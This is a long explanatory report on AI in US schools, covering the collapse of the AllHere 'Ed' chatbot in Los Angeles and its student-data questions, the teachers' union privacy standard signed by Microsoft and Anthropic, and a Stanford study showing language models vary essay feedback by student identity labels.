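Alberto Carvalho, then the superintendent, unveiled Ed on 20 March 2024 at an event that California's governor and the city's mayor attended. He said that 55,000 students at 101 schools could use it immediately and the whole district would have it by the autumn (Keierleber and Moore, 2026, *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*). The next month he told an education-technology conference that Ed would speak 100 languages and that "he's going to fall in love with you".

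Ed appeared as a smiling sun. The local news outlet LAist reported that it could direct students to mental health resources, tell them what the cafeteria was serving and wake them up in the morning. Parents could ask what grade their child had in maths. To answer such questions, Ed drew on several of the district's databases. The records included academic performance and special education accommodations, according to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*, a story first published by The 74, a non-profit education news site.

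AllHere had little experience of building systems like Ed. Its earlier product sent text messages to students who were missing school or falling behind, and the Miami-Dade district agreed in October 2022 to buy it for $1.89 million. In EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), one expert saw no evidence that AllHere had worked as a systems integrator, a firm that connects a client's separate databases. Connecting the databases for Ed was probably harder than getting a language model to chat. The district says it chose AllHere through a rigorous and competitive tender.

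Few people used Ed. The district later said the pilot involved a sample of students and parents at each of a small number of schools. In July 2024, reporters struggled to find anyone who had tried it. By then the district had paid AllHere about $3 million of a contract worth up to $6.2 million.

### The collapse and the investigations

AllHere furloughed most of its staff in June 2024, and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district turned the chatbot off, at first temporarily. AllHere's chief technology officer told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that he had stayed on with "a very small team" to help with the transition. In September the company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, the American procedure for closing a company and selling its assets.

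On 19 November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft against Smith-Griffin, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). Prosecutors allege that she defrauded investors of nearly $10 million. According to the indictment, she told them in 2021 that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million the year before, when it had earned about $11,000. The identity-theft charge concerns her alleged impersonation of a financial consultant by email and does not involve students' identities.

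Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The court postponed hearings three times in 2025 so the two sides could work on a "possible disposition", which often means a plea agreement. The last postponement, on 25 September, was for 60 days. When Keierleber and Moore checked the court file in March 2026, they found no activity since then.

In February 2026, as part of a separate federal investigation, the FBI searched the home and office of Carvalho, the superintendent. Agents also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant who had represented AllHere and claimed a $630,000 commission on the Los Angeles contract. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that the searches concerned AllHere, but the authorities have not confirmed this. Keierleber and Moore obtained a calendar invitation from Kerr to senior district staff for an "AllHere Meeting" in January 2023, five months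 before the board's vote. They could not establish whether the meeting took place. Carvalho has denied any wrongdoing and any part in selecting the company.

Carvalho resigned on 21 June 2026, days before the board planned to vote on dismissing him. The authorities had not accused him of any crime at that point, according to the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). Dale's *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned* reports that the board, in a letter to him, accused him of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and of attending dinners while the district was choosing a vendor. His lawyers call the letter a "political hit job". They say that earlier inquiries into AllHere cleared him, and that an investigation report the district released in August 2026 confirms he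 broke no laws.

These disputes are about money and gifts, but two other inquiries should have examined what happened to the children's records. In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts, which he expected to finish in about three months. Nineteen months later the task force had published nothing. The district's inspector general, an independent internal watchdog, also opened an investigation, but the office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere.

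### What the former engineer alleged

Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. He told The 74 that he had warned the district, its inspector general and state education officials about Ed, and that none had responded. The inspector general's staff interviewed him by video on 2 July, the day after The 74 published his account.

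Whiteley's main allegation was that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, the text a language model reads before it replies, even when that information was irrelevant to the question. According to LA School Report, he believed this broke the district's privacy policies and industry standards and exposed students to hacking. He also alleged that AllHere shared prompts unnecessarily with outside companies and processed them on servers abroad.

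The hacking risk was plausible, since criminals had broken into the district's systems in 2022 and published stolen files, including psychological assessments of students. But Whiteley described only a risk to Ed's data, and nobody has shown that anyone stole it.

The district replied that it had closely reviewed the platform throughout its development for compliance with privacy laws and its own policies. A spokesperson added that AllHere could not store student data outside the United States without the district's permission. This doesn't fully answer the allegation, because a server in another country can process a prompt and return an answer without storing anything. Engineers often spread requests across data centres in several countries to get around capacity limits, so the routing Whiteley described could have an innocent explanation and still surprise parents. The district's general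 assurance also did not address what the prompts contained.

Whiteley had lost his job, which might have given him a grievance, but he had seen the system from the inside. His main claim is easy to check, because anyone with access to a sample of the prompts could see what was in them. The district has not published such a check, so the claim remains a credible allegation, not an established breach.

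### One question about attendance

Suppose Dani's school had a chatbot like this, and Dani's mother asked it in Spanish how many days Dani had missed this term. She has logged in, so the software can already identify her and her child.

In a design like the one Whiteley described, the software builds a prompt from the vendor's instructions, the mother's question and a profile of Dani. The profile might hold Dani's name, student number, date of birth, grades, English-learner label, attendance and any special education accommodations. The software sends the whole prompt to the company that runs the model. The model uses the four absences in the profile to answer correctly in Spanish, so Dani's mother has no reason to suspect that the company also received the rest of the profile.

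The vendor and the model company may now both have copies of the profile in their logs, for as long as each keeps them. A language model does not retain earlier messages by itself, so chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. If she asks five more questions, the software will have sent the profile six times, creating more copies.

Data minimisation means sending only the data a task needs. European law makes it a general duty, and COPPA imposes a narrower American version by banning the collection of more data than an activity requires. Here the software would replace Dani's name with "the student" and send the model only the question and a list of possible lookups (attendance, grades, bus times, menus). The model would reply with the name of one lookup, "attendance, this term". The district's server would check that this parent may see this child's attendance,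 count four absences and put the number into a ready-made Spanish sentence.

The model company would learn only that somebody had asked about a student's absences. The student's date of birth, grades, disability information and number of absences, four, would all stay within the district. This design was not unusual in 2024. In June 2023, the same month that the Los Angeles board approved the contract, OpenAI had released a feature that let its models request lookups.

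Data minimisation removes less when the question is broader. If Dani's mother asks why Dani is struggling in maths, a useful answer might need grades, absences and the English-learner label together. The software could still leave out the name, student number and birth date, but a rare disability combined with a school's name can identify a child without them. Her mother might also type something private that the software fails to remove. A chatbot marketed as a personal assistant for everything makes it harder to decide in advance which data a task needs than a narrower tool would, and a vendor in a hurry may send all of it.

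A vendor could argue that the fuller prompt might let the model notice something useful, such as absences that always fall on the day of a maths test, and that the vendor's contract with the model company forbids keeping the data. Both arguments have some merit, but Dani's mother didn't ask for the analysis or the risk. The contract also stops protecting Dani if there is no longer a working company to honour it.

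### What happens to the records when a vendor fails

In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a trustee takes control of what the company owned, sells it and pays the creditors. The assets sold can include customer data. In 2014 ConnectEDU, an American company that helped students plan for college and work, went bankrupt after promising users that they could delete their information before any sale. The FTC wrote to the court to object that the planned sale might break that promise.

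California districts are in a better position than those users were. Since 2015 the state's education code has required contracts that involve student records to state that the records remain the district's property, and to include the vendor's certification that it will not keep them after the contract ends. A trustee would therefore have had a weak claim to sell Los Angeles students' grades. But owning the records does not help the district find every copy. Records can survive in backups, error logs, a model company's systems and former employees' laptops, and someone who understands the system has to delete them. By July 2024 AllHere had only a handful of people left to do it.

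Federal bankruptcy law does little to fill the gap. It restricts sales of personal information that would violate a company's privacy policy, but it defines that information as what individuals provide to get a product or service for personal or household use. Records that a district supplies under contract arguably fall outside that definition. When a hospital or clinic goes bankrupt, the law sets procedures for the trustee to notify patients and destroy unclaimed records, but it has no equivalent for student records.

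When asked what would happen to the Los Angeles data, the district cited the security terms that bound AllHere. It did not say which copies existed or who had confirmed their deletion. The public still does not know what happened to the copies, but that is not evidence that anyone misused them.

A district can reduce this risk before it signs a contract. It can keep the records on its own servers and let the vendor's software request single facts from them, or encrypt the vendor's copies with keys only the district holds. It can also hold back part of the payment until an outside auditor confirms deletion. The first two measures are stronger because they still work when the vendor has no staff or money. Data minimisation also helps, because it leaves fewer records for a bankrupt vendor to lose.

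### What families were told and whether they could refuse

Families heard a lot about what Ed would do for their children, but the district's public assurances about privacy became prominent only after the company had collapsed and Whiteley had spoken. It is unclear from press coverage whether families could have kept their children's records out of the system. Under FERPA's school-official exception, the district did not have to offer that choice.

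A student could presumably have ignored the chatbot, but that would have kept only new conversations out of it. If the district had already connected the records of everyone in the pilot, AllHere could still have had the grades and accommodations of a child who never used the chatbot. Choosing not to use this kind of tool is separate from choosing to keep one's records out of it, and the second choice matters more to a family whose child has a disability. Parents disclose a diagnosis so that a school can arrange support, and few would expect it to be sent along with a question about lunch.

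Families would have had trouble finding out afterwards how the district chose AllHere. In September 2024, the news site The 74 asked the district for the rival bids and for the documents showing how it had judged AllHere's qualifications. Seventeen months later, an official wrote back to ask whether The 74 still wanted them.

### What a fraud case cannot show about AI

The alleged fraud concerns AllHere's revenue in 2020, before Ed existed, and a company selling any other product could have misstated its revenue in the same way. The Los Angeles district had a similar failure without a language model. In 2013 it set out to give every student an iPad, but the plan faltered amid slow delivery, poor teacher training and an FBI investigation, which ended without charges, into how the district had awarded the contracts. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*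 (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) describes both episodes.

Ed also provides almost no evidence on whether AI tutors help or harm learning, because so few students used it. Whiteley's allegations are more relevant to language models. Older school software also collected too much data, but it rarely had a reason to send a child's whole file to another company each time someone asked a question. Sending the whole file is the easy way to build a product with a language model, and parents cannot tell from the screen that it has happened.

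Experts interviewed by Peetz Stephens and colleagues recommend having several people vet a tool, distrusting word-of-mouth recommendations and testing the tool with a small group before launch. Checking AllHere's finances might not have been enough, since its investors had more reason than a school board to examine the accounts, and prosecutors say they were deceived with false figures. A small test would have shown whether the chatbot worked, but not whether it was sending out too much student data, because testers see only the answers. Someone at the district would have had to read the prompts to find that out.

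## The teachers' union privacy standard signed by Microsoft and Anthropic

When AllHere collapsed, Los Angeles could cite the security terms it had negotiated. Most districts have less bargaining power and take the terms a company offers. On 9 September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a standard set of privacy and safety terms that a district can add to its existing contract. Microsoft signed first, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 10 November.

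Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, signed the standard on behalf of the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training centre in New York. The union set up the academy in 2025 with $23 million over five years from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies help fund the body that judges whether they comply. The AFT, which gets most of its income from members' dues, can also expel a company from the standard.

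### Which data and products count

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets out ten principles in 31 pages. It defines student data as any information directly related to an identifiable student, including prompts, the system's replies and anything the system retains between sessions. Nearly all of Dani's learner record would count as student data. The standard gives teachers' data the same protection.

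The definition of a covered product is much narrower. The terms apply to generative AI that a company designs and markets primarily for students, educators and administrators, and that people log in to under an agreement with the school. They exclude general-purpose office, search and communication products, even when a school licenses them. A reading tutor built for classrooms is covered, but a general assistant inside the district's office software probably isn't, though students may use it for the same homework. Dani's tutor also seems to be excluded if it comes from a small company that rents its model from Anthropic, because that company has not signed.

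Anthropic's agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction has the same definitions. Its school product, Claude for Teachers, serves teachers and other staff, so the terms mainly protect what adults upload about children, which can be a lot. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center criticised Anthropic for encouraging teachers to upload class rosters, diagnostic data and attendance. Sparks (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that Anthropic clarified in August that uploading student work without the district's approval might break FERPA. A teacher who signs up without a district agreement appears to get none of the standard's protection.

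### What companies may do with student data

Principle 1 forbids a company to use student or teacher data, even with names removed, to train, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. The ban never expires, and it covers data the company collected before it signed. Neither COPPA nor California's student-privacy law imposes a ban this broad.

The one exception is for safety and security. A company may use the minimum data needed to detect or prevent harms such as self-harm, grooming, bullying and hacking, and may improve its detection software. If the academy asks, a senior officer must confirm in writing each year that the company trained nothing else on the data.

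Principle 2 allows companies to collect only the data a product strictly needs. They may not track a student's precise location, log keystrokes, take voiceprints, infer emotions or build long-term profiles unless the district approves in writing. An adaptive tutor depends on something close to a long-term profile, so a district that wants such a tutor will presumably approve the profile. The standard gives families no part in that decision. Microsoft also negotiated an exemption for two tools that coach students in public speaking.

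Under Principle 3 the data belongs to the district and its students. Apart from legal duties and child safety, the company may use it only to deliver the service the district has contracted for, which the unions call "authorized educational purposes". It may not sell the data, advertise with it or develop products from it. The district decides how long to keep the data and when to delete it, but the company then has up to 180 days to clear its live systems. Backups also have a 180-day limit, and the text does not make clear whether that period starts when the first one ends. AllHere went from furloughs to bankruptcy in well under 180 days, so a failing vendor could close with a deletion order still pending.

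Principle 3 also requires that, if the district leaves memory switched on, students be able to see what the tool has saved, permanently erase it, and use the tool without memory. For younger students, a parent does this through the district. Dani could find the note "stress at home" and delete it, which neither COPPA nor FERPA gives a thirteen-year-old the power to do.

Under Principle 10, the bans on selling data and on training continue after the contract ends. The standard is inconsistent about how long a company must report data breaches. Under Principle 9 the duty lasts as long as the company holds the data, but under Principle 10 it ends after two years at the latest. A district's lawyer would do well to write the longer period into the contract.

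### Companion chatbots and automated decisions

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers such chatbots, after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one, killed himself. In May 2026 the AFT called for a ban on social companion chatbots for children under 16.

Principle 4 applies a version of that ban to school products. A company may not offer companion-style features designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency, simulate friendship, draw out sensitive information, or hold students' attention for longer than the learning task requires. The word "designed" makes the company's intent important. The Los Angeles superintendent's promise that Ed would fall in love with students would have been some evidence of that intent. A tutor that remembers Dani's parents were fighting, and asks about them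 the next evening, could create as much attachment without such a promise, and the district would struggle to prove the company intended it. The ban also does not cover companion apps that teenagers use on their own phones.

Principle 4 also requires meaningful human review, or prior approval, before an AI system makes decisions for students or teachers. Features that act for a student outside the company's own systems, such as sending messages or making purchases, must stay off until an administrator enables them. The standard lists some uses as prohibited, including automated discipline, placement in courses and emotional assessment, but the list only obliges the academy to teach educators to avoid them. The standard imposes no obligations on districts, so a principal who steers Dani out of algebra because of an old risk flag does not violate it.

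### Security, fairness and families

Principle 6 requires encryption, multi-factor login for company staff and a yearly attempt by outside testers to break in. Principle 5 requires independent certificates of how the company manages security, privacy and AI. Microsoft does not yet hold the certificate for managing AI and aims to have it by the end of 2027. The audits for these certificates examine a company's procedures, so a district would have to ask separately what happened to its own students' conversations. Under Principle 9, the company must notify the district of features that collect new data, let the district switch them off, and allow it to export its data for free if it wants to leave.

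Principle 8 bars tools that perform materially worse for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners, unless the company discloses the gap and presents a plan to fix it. Each company must also pay for an independent, peer-reviewed study of how its products perform for different groups, conducted by researchers it cannot choose or overrule. The standard does not authorise companies to collect students' race or disability status for this study, so the researchers must rely on public datasets, separately authorised studies, aggregate findings or synthetic data. This protects privacy but makes unequal outcomes harder to find, because researchers may not know which students belong to which group.

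Principle 7 is titled "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families" but adds no duty to ask for consent. Companies must publish a plain-language guide and an FAQ within 90 days, and Microsoft released its guidance for parents on 2 December. Under the standard, these materials are not commitments, and no outsider may rely on them in court. When COPPA requires a parent's consent and the company acts only on the district's instructions, the standard leaves the district to obtain that consent.

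### How the terms reach a school, and who can enforce them

From 1 November 2026, Microsoft offers every American school district a contract rider with the standard's terms, according to its fact sheet *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*. A rider is an extra document that changes part of an existing contract. If a district already licenses Microsoft's products, it can ask for the terms and Microsoft will attach them, with no need to renegotiate or renew. The rider's wording can differ from the standard's as long as the protection is at least as strong.

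Microsoft's existing contracts do not change automatically on that date, although some press coverage gave that impression. The terms become enforceable once a district writes them into its agreement (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic went further by applying the terms automatically to its existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which draws on the union's announcement.

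Once a district's contract includes the terms, the district can sue for damages or end the contract if the company fails to fix a serious violation. The academy and the AFT can demand a correction, expel the company and announce the expulsion, and they can go straight to court to stop urgent harm. The company gets a reasonable time to fix most problems first. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and a company may leave on 60 days' notice. Expulsion does not release a company from terms already in a district's contract, and a voluntary exit should not either, because that contract is a separate agreement.

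Parents and students are not on this list of enforcers. In American law an outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the parties intended to allow it, and courts tend to presume that a government body's contracts give members of the public no such right. A parent's lawyer could point to the preamble, which says the agreement exists because "children come first". The lawyer could also argue that the agreement expressly rules out enforcement by outsiders for only two duties, the family materials and the fairness study, and so perhaps leaves it open for the rest. A court would more likely focus on the fact that the text names the district, the academy and the union as enforcers and never names families. The agreement does provide for some lawsuits by users, because each company must defend the academy and the AFT against claims that a district or its users bring over a product.

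### A stolen log

Suppose Dani's district has adopted the standard. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a subcontractor that stores the tutor's logs finds that someone has used a stolen password to copy a week of conversations, including Dani's.

The company must notify the district within 72 hours of learning of a suspected breach. The standard counts subcontractors as part of the company, so the 72 hours arguably start when the subcontractor discovers the breach, and the district should hear by 9 a.m. on Thursday even if the investigation has barely begun. The standard doesn't require anyone to tell Dani, and state breach laws may not either, since most cover data such as Social Security numbers and bank details.

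The district's options depend on how the thief got in. If the subcontractor followed every security rule, the company may not have broken any term. If the subcontractor's staff logged in with only a password, the company has violated Principle 6 and is responsible for the subcontractor's failure. The standard's right to terminate covers violations that a company leaves unfixed, so if the district demands a fix and the company adds a second login step within a week, the contract probably continues, even though the stolen conversations can't be recovered.

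The district can still claim its losses. If it spent $60,000 on letters and a helpline, it can sue for that sum, subject to the liability cap that software licences usually include. It can't claim for Dani's embarrassment, which is not the district's loss, and the standard sets no fixed penalty for it.

### A new use for old conversations

Suppose no data leaks, but the vendor wants to use three years of tutoring conversations to train a model that predicts which students will fail algebra. COPPA's rules don't settle whether a school's authorisation would cover this. Under the standard, Principle 1 bars the training and Principle 3 bars the product development, even if the vendor removes the names or waits until the contract ends.

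The district can waive most of the limits in Principle 2, but neither the district nor families can waive the training ban. The standard would forbid even an opt-in scheme for donating voice recordings if the recordings came from the tutor.

The vendor may keep telemetry (technical data about how people use the product) after removing anything that could identify a student or teacher. For example, it could count how often students abandon long hints and then shorten the hints. It may not use telemetry to train generative models or to profile students. Sparks questions whether removing names is enough, and imagines a teacher's notes on dyslexia, a student's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another teacher's letter about a divorce, which together point to one child. Researchers have shown that current models can re-identify people from scattered details like these, though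 Sparks found no study that used student data. The example mostly involves full text, which the standard treats as protected data. The risk is greater if a company misclassifies such text as telemetry, which a district could not easily detect.

The other route is the safety exception, which could let a vendor use Dani's remark about the fight at home to improve a detector for abuse or self-harm without asking Dani. The exception answers a real need, since educators interviewed by Harvey and colleagues feared that a child's report of abuse would go unnoticed. But it is also most likely to cover the remarks students would least want a company to reuse.

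### The pledge that came before

Microsoft had signed a similar commitment twelve years earlier, the Student Privacy Pledge, which the Future of Privacy Forum and the Software & Information Industry Association launched with fourteen companies in October 2014. THE Journal's *Major Ed Tech Companies Sign Student Data Privacy Pledge* (2014) lists its eight commitments, including not to sell student information or target advertising based on students' behaviour, to use data only for authorised educational purposes, and to limit how long they kept it.

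The old pledge was broader than the 2026 standard in two respects. It applied whether or not a company had a formal contract with the school, so it covered teachers who signed up on their own. It also committed companies to help parents correct errors in their children's information. The 2026 standard lets students view and erase a tool's memory but gives parents no general right of correction beyond what FERPA provides.

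The pledge was hard to enforce because a district could not sue over it unless the district's own contract repeated the promise. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to act against Google, which had signed by then, but no public action followed. Critics also noticed that schools could authorise some of what the pledge forbade. Privacy SOS's *Major tech firms promise not to violate student rights* raised this objection about personal profiles in 2014, and it applies equally to Principle 2.

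More than 400 companies eventually signed the Future of Privacy Forum's pledge. *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that the Forum retired it because state laws, by then in at least 40 states, had overtaken it, and because it wasn't written with AI in mind. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* (Keierleber) quotes Microsoft's argument that companies must act until lawmakers write rules for AI. The pledge's history gives this some support, since laws did arrive. But California passed its student-privacy law before the pledge began, so the pledge can't have prompted that law.

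Amelia Vance, the lawyer who leads the Public Interest Privacy Center, told Keierleber that the new standard is far from the first such industry-led effort. In 2025 she had told Education Week that she wanted the federal government to check that companies were not making false promises. Vance is right that the industry has made similar efforts before, but the rider gives districts a right to sue that the 2014 pledge lacked. To use that right, a district still has to notice a violation on servers it can't see and decide that suing Microsoft is worth the money.

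### What the standard leaves out

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother, joined the campaign for a pause on AI in New York's schools after her son, then in fourth grade, told her that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing books in his classroom. She called the standard "a giant nothingburger" that does too little about AI's effects on learning and well-being. She is right about learning, because none of the ten principles requires a company to show that its product helps students learn, and the study each company must fund concerns fairness and accessibility. Her criticism is weaker on well-being, which the companion ban and the required protocols for self-harm and suicide directly address.

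The standard's defenders can reply that a privacy contract doesn't have to settle whether children should use AI, and that districts remain free to refuse it. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York City branch, welcomed the terms and still supports the city's pause on student use. The danger is that schools will take privacy approval as a recommendation, a concern that Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, raised in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (Gecker, 2026).

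Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Gecker that the standard could spare districts from negotiating alone with large companies, in a market where richer districts have won better terms. This seems to be the best argument for the standard. But districts benefit only if they ask for it, and those without a privacy lawyer may be the last to learn that they can.

### Who has adopted it

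By 2 December about two dozen districts had told Microsoft they were interested in adding the terms, according to Justin Spelhaug, who runs its schools work. That is about one in 500 of the roughly 13,000 districts in the United States. Neither Spelhaug nor the union said how many riders had been signed. For Anthropic, the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Anthropic Sign Binding AI Safety and Privacy Agreement* (2026) refers to "thousands" of schools. That figure is plausible because no district has to opt in, but it counts schools whose teachers may use Claude, so it is little guide to how many students' records are involved.

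OpenAI told Gecker in September that it looked forward to finalising its own agreement, but press reports in early December still named only Microsoft and Anthropic as signatories. Weingarten had contacted Google before the September announcement, hoping it would sign. Google is the largest supplier of education technology to American schools and is now in dispute with several districts over its AI features. It did not answer when Gecker asked whether it would offer similar protections.

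## Essay feedback that changes with the student's label

The standard that Microsoft and Anthropic signed bars tools that perform materially worse for English learners, students of colour or students with disabilities. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested whether AI feedback on essays treats such students differently. They sent the same essays to the same language models many times, changing only a sentence about the writer, and found that the comments changed with that sentence.

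### One essay, thirteen prompts

The three Stanford researchers drew 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders from PERSUADE, a public collection of student writing. Half were letters to a principal about whether to require community service, and the rest argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers used two models from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two from Meta, the larger Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports that classroom products such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI commonly run on models like these.

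Tan and colleagues prompted each model to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on particular passages to help the student revise. They ran this prompt once with no information about the student, as a baseline, and twelve more times with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". The other sentences described the student as White, Hispanic, Asian, male, female, motivated, an English learner, learning disabled, or above or below the class's academic standards. With 600 essays and four models, each of the thirteen prompts produced 2,400 sets of comments.

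The title borrows the linguistic term "marked", which describes a category that speakers name explicitly, as in "female engineer", while treating the unmarked one as normal. Tan and colleagues therefore compared feedback for Black, Hispanic and Asian students with feedback for White students, and likewise compared female with male, unmotivated with motivated, and low-achieving with high-achieving students. They compared feedback given under the English-learner and learning-disability labels with feedback given without a label.

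### Measuring the change in wording

A language model words its comments differently each time, so a few side-by-side examples would prove little. Tan and colleagues pooled all the feedback for each label in a pair and calculated which words were distinctive of each pool. They used a form of the log-odds ratio that Burt Monroe and colleagues published in 2008.

Suppose a word appears y₁ times among the n₁ words of the first pool and y₂ times among the n₂ words of the second. In the simplest version, a is the word's count in both pools together (y₁ + y₂) and A is the total number of words (n₁ + n₂). The difference between the pools is

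δ = ln( (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a) ) − ln( (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a) )

Each logarithm is taken of the odds of meeting the word in one pool. Adding a and A builds in a starting assumption that the word is equally common in both, which the data must then overcome. The next step divides δ by its uncertainty:

z = δ / √( 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a) )

In an invented example, "polished" appears 60 times in one pool of 100,000 words and 20 times in another, which gives a δ of about 0.34 and a z of about 2.6. A rare word that appears three times and once has the same three-to-one ratio and almost the same δ, but its z is only about 0.6, because a difference based on four occurrences could easily be due to chance.

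Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens by chance about one time in twenty. Some of the thousands of words in the feedback would still pass by chance, so they kept only those that passed for more than one model. They also removed common words and essay-topic words such as "alien", merged near-synonyms, and listed the top 20 for each label.

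Their second measure, concentration, is the percentage of words in the feedback that come from a label's list of 20 typical words, again leaving out common and topic words. The words typical of the "Black" label made up 1.04% of the feedback when the prompt had no label. Adding the label raised this to 2.91%, an increase of 180%. In feedback with 100 counted words, the student would see about three of these words instead of one.

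The "White" label also raised the share of these words, by 0.35 points, so any mention of race brought in some of the same language. The words were about twice as common under the "Black" label as under the "White" one, rather than nearly three times as common. All these estimates control for the essay's score, the real author's characteristics, the writing task and the model.

| Label added | Some typical words | Share with no label | Share with the label | Increase |
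|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | powerful, systemic, experience | 1.0% | 2.9% | 180% |
| Hispanic | family, English, cultural | 1.7% | 3.7% | 118% |
| Learning disability | easier, shorter, let's | 3.3% | 6.6% | 102% |
| English learner | spelling, vocabulary, tense | 4.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love | 5.8% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% | 59% |
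| Low achievement | error, proofread, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% | 22% |
| Female | empathy, wonderful, love | 6.1% | 6.7% | 9% |

The percentages exaggerate the effect for words that were rare to begin with. The label "unmotivated" added 4.26 points, more than twice as much as "Black". The measure is also partly circular, because the researchers chose each word list from the same feedback in which they then counted those words. The shares were therefore almost certain to rise, and the size of the increase is the useful information.

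### What students would have read

When the student was labeled an English learner, the models' comments focused on correctness, and words such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" became less common. One comment read "The correct spelling is 'technology'." With no label, a typical comment was "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." The essays contained the same mistakes in both cases.

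The "Hispanic" label had a similar effect, although it gave no information about language. Students with that label were reminded to use "standard English spelling and grammar", and one comment suggested adding "family responsibilities" as an example. A student labelled Asian was told to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Students labelled White were more often asked for evidence and discouraged from writing in the first person.

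Other labels led to warmer feedback. Comments to students labeled unmotivated included "I love this example!" and "Let's try to use evidence from the article to support this point", while students labeled motivated got direct advice on rephrasing. One comment to a student labeled Black was "Your personal story is powerful!", and one model used the phrase "girls like us" to a student labeled female.

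The stereotypes about race and gender depended partly on the assignment. Tan and colleagues found that the word lists for identity labels shared only 24–38% of their words between the two writing tasks, compared with 63–72% for labels about learning needs and motivation. Some of the words that differed were near-synonyms, but a prompt about community service probably leads to more talk of leadership than one about Mars.

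### How praise can hold a student back

Tan and colleagues found that this feedback was biased, with more praise and less substantive criticism for students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning disabled.

Suppose Dani writes a letter to the principal claiming, without evidence, that community service makes students happier. If Dani gets a request for evidence, Dani has to find some and learns something about persuading a principal. If Dani gets praise for a powerful letter and corrections to two apostrophes, Dani fixes the apostrophes and hands in the same argument. Dani wouldn't know that any advice was missing, and after a year of such feedback could be well behind a classmate who kept getting requests for evidence. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that she worried Black and Hispanic students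 might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

Encouragement can also help, especially for a student who expects to fail, and many educators want teaching to acknowledge students' backgrounds. But a comment can be warm and still ask for evidence. Some evidence suggests that students need the criticism. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, found that students revised better when teaching assistants adopted more of the AI's constructive criticisms. The assistants chose which suggestions to use, though, so this finding does not prove that the criticism caused the improvement.

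Human teachers show the same pattern. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which teachers, especially White teachers, over-praised minority students' work or held back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Teachers' grades can be biased too. The education researcher David Quinn gave teachers a second-grader's story in which the writer's brother was called either Dashawn or Connor. 35% of teachers rated the "Connor" version at grade level or above, against about 30% for "Dashawn", according to The Hechinger Report. The gap disappeared when teachers graded against specific criteria, so Quinn (2022) recommends standard rubrics.

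In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, Tan (2026) says she thinks language models have picked up human biases from the human writing they learn from, although the experiment did not test the cause. She points out that a teacher who knows a student may lead with encouragement and can change approach the next week, whereas the models applied the same pattern to every student with a given label.

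### Earlier audits and newer models

Researchers had been running similar tests on grades since 2023. Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave ChatGPT identical writing with different descriptions of an invented eighth-grader. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, identifies the model as ChatGPT 3.5. Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, reports that scores did not differ significantly between students labelled Black and White, but that students described as low-income or at public schools scored lower than affluent students at elite private schools. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's safeguards covered explicit mentions of race but not hints of it.

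Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *GenAI is Racist. Period*, changed one word in a short essay so that the student studied to either rap or classical music. They ran each version 50 times on five models. All five gave the "classical" version a higher average score, but the gap was statistically significant only for GPT-4 Turbo, at 1.7 points out of 100. Claude Opus wrote its feedback to the "classical" student at a reading level almost one grade higher than its feedback to the "rap" student. These differences are too small to be strong evidence for the title's claim.

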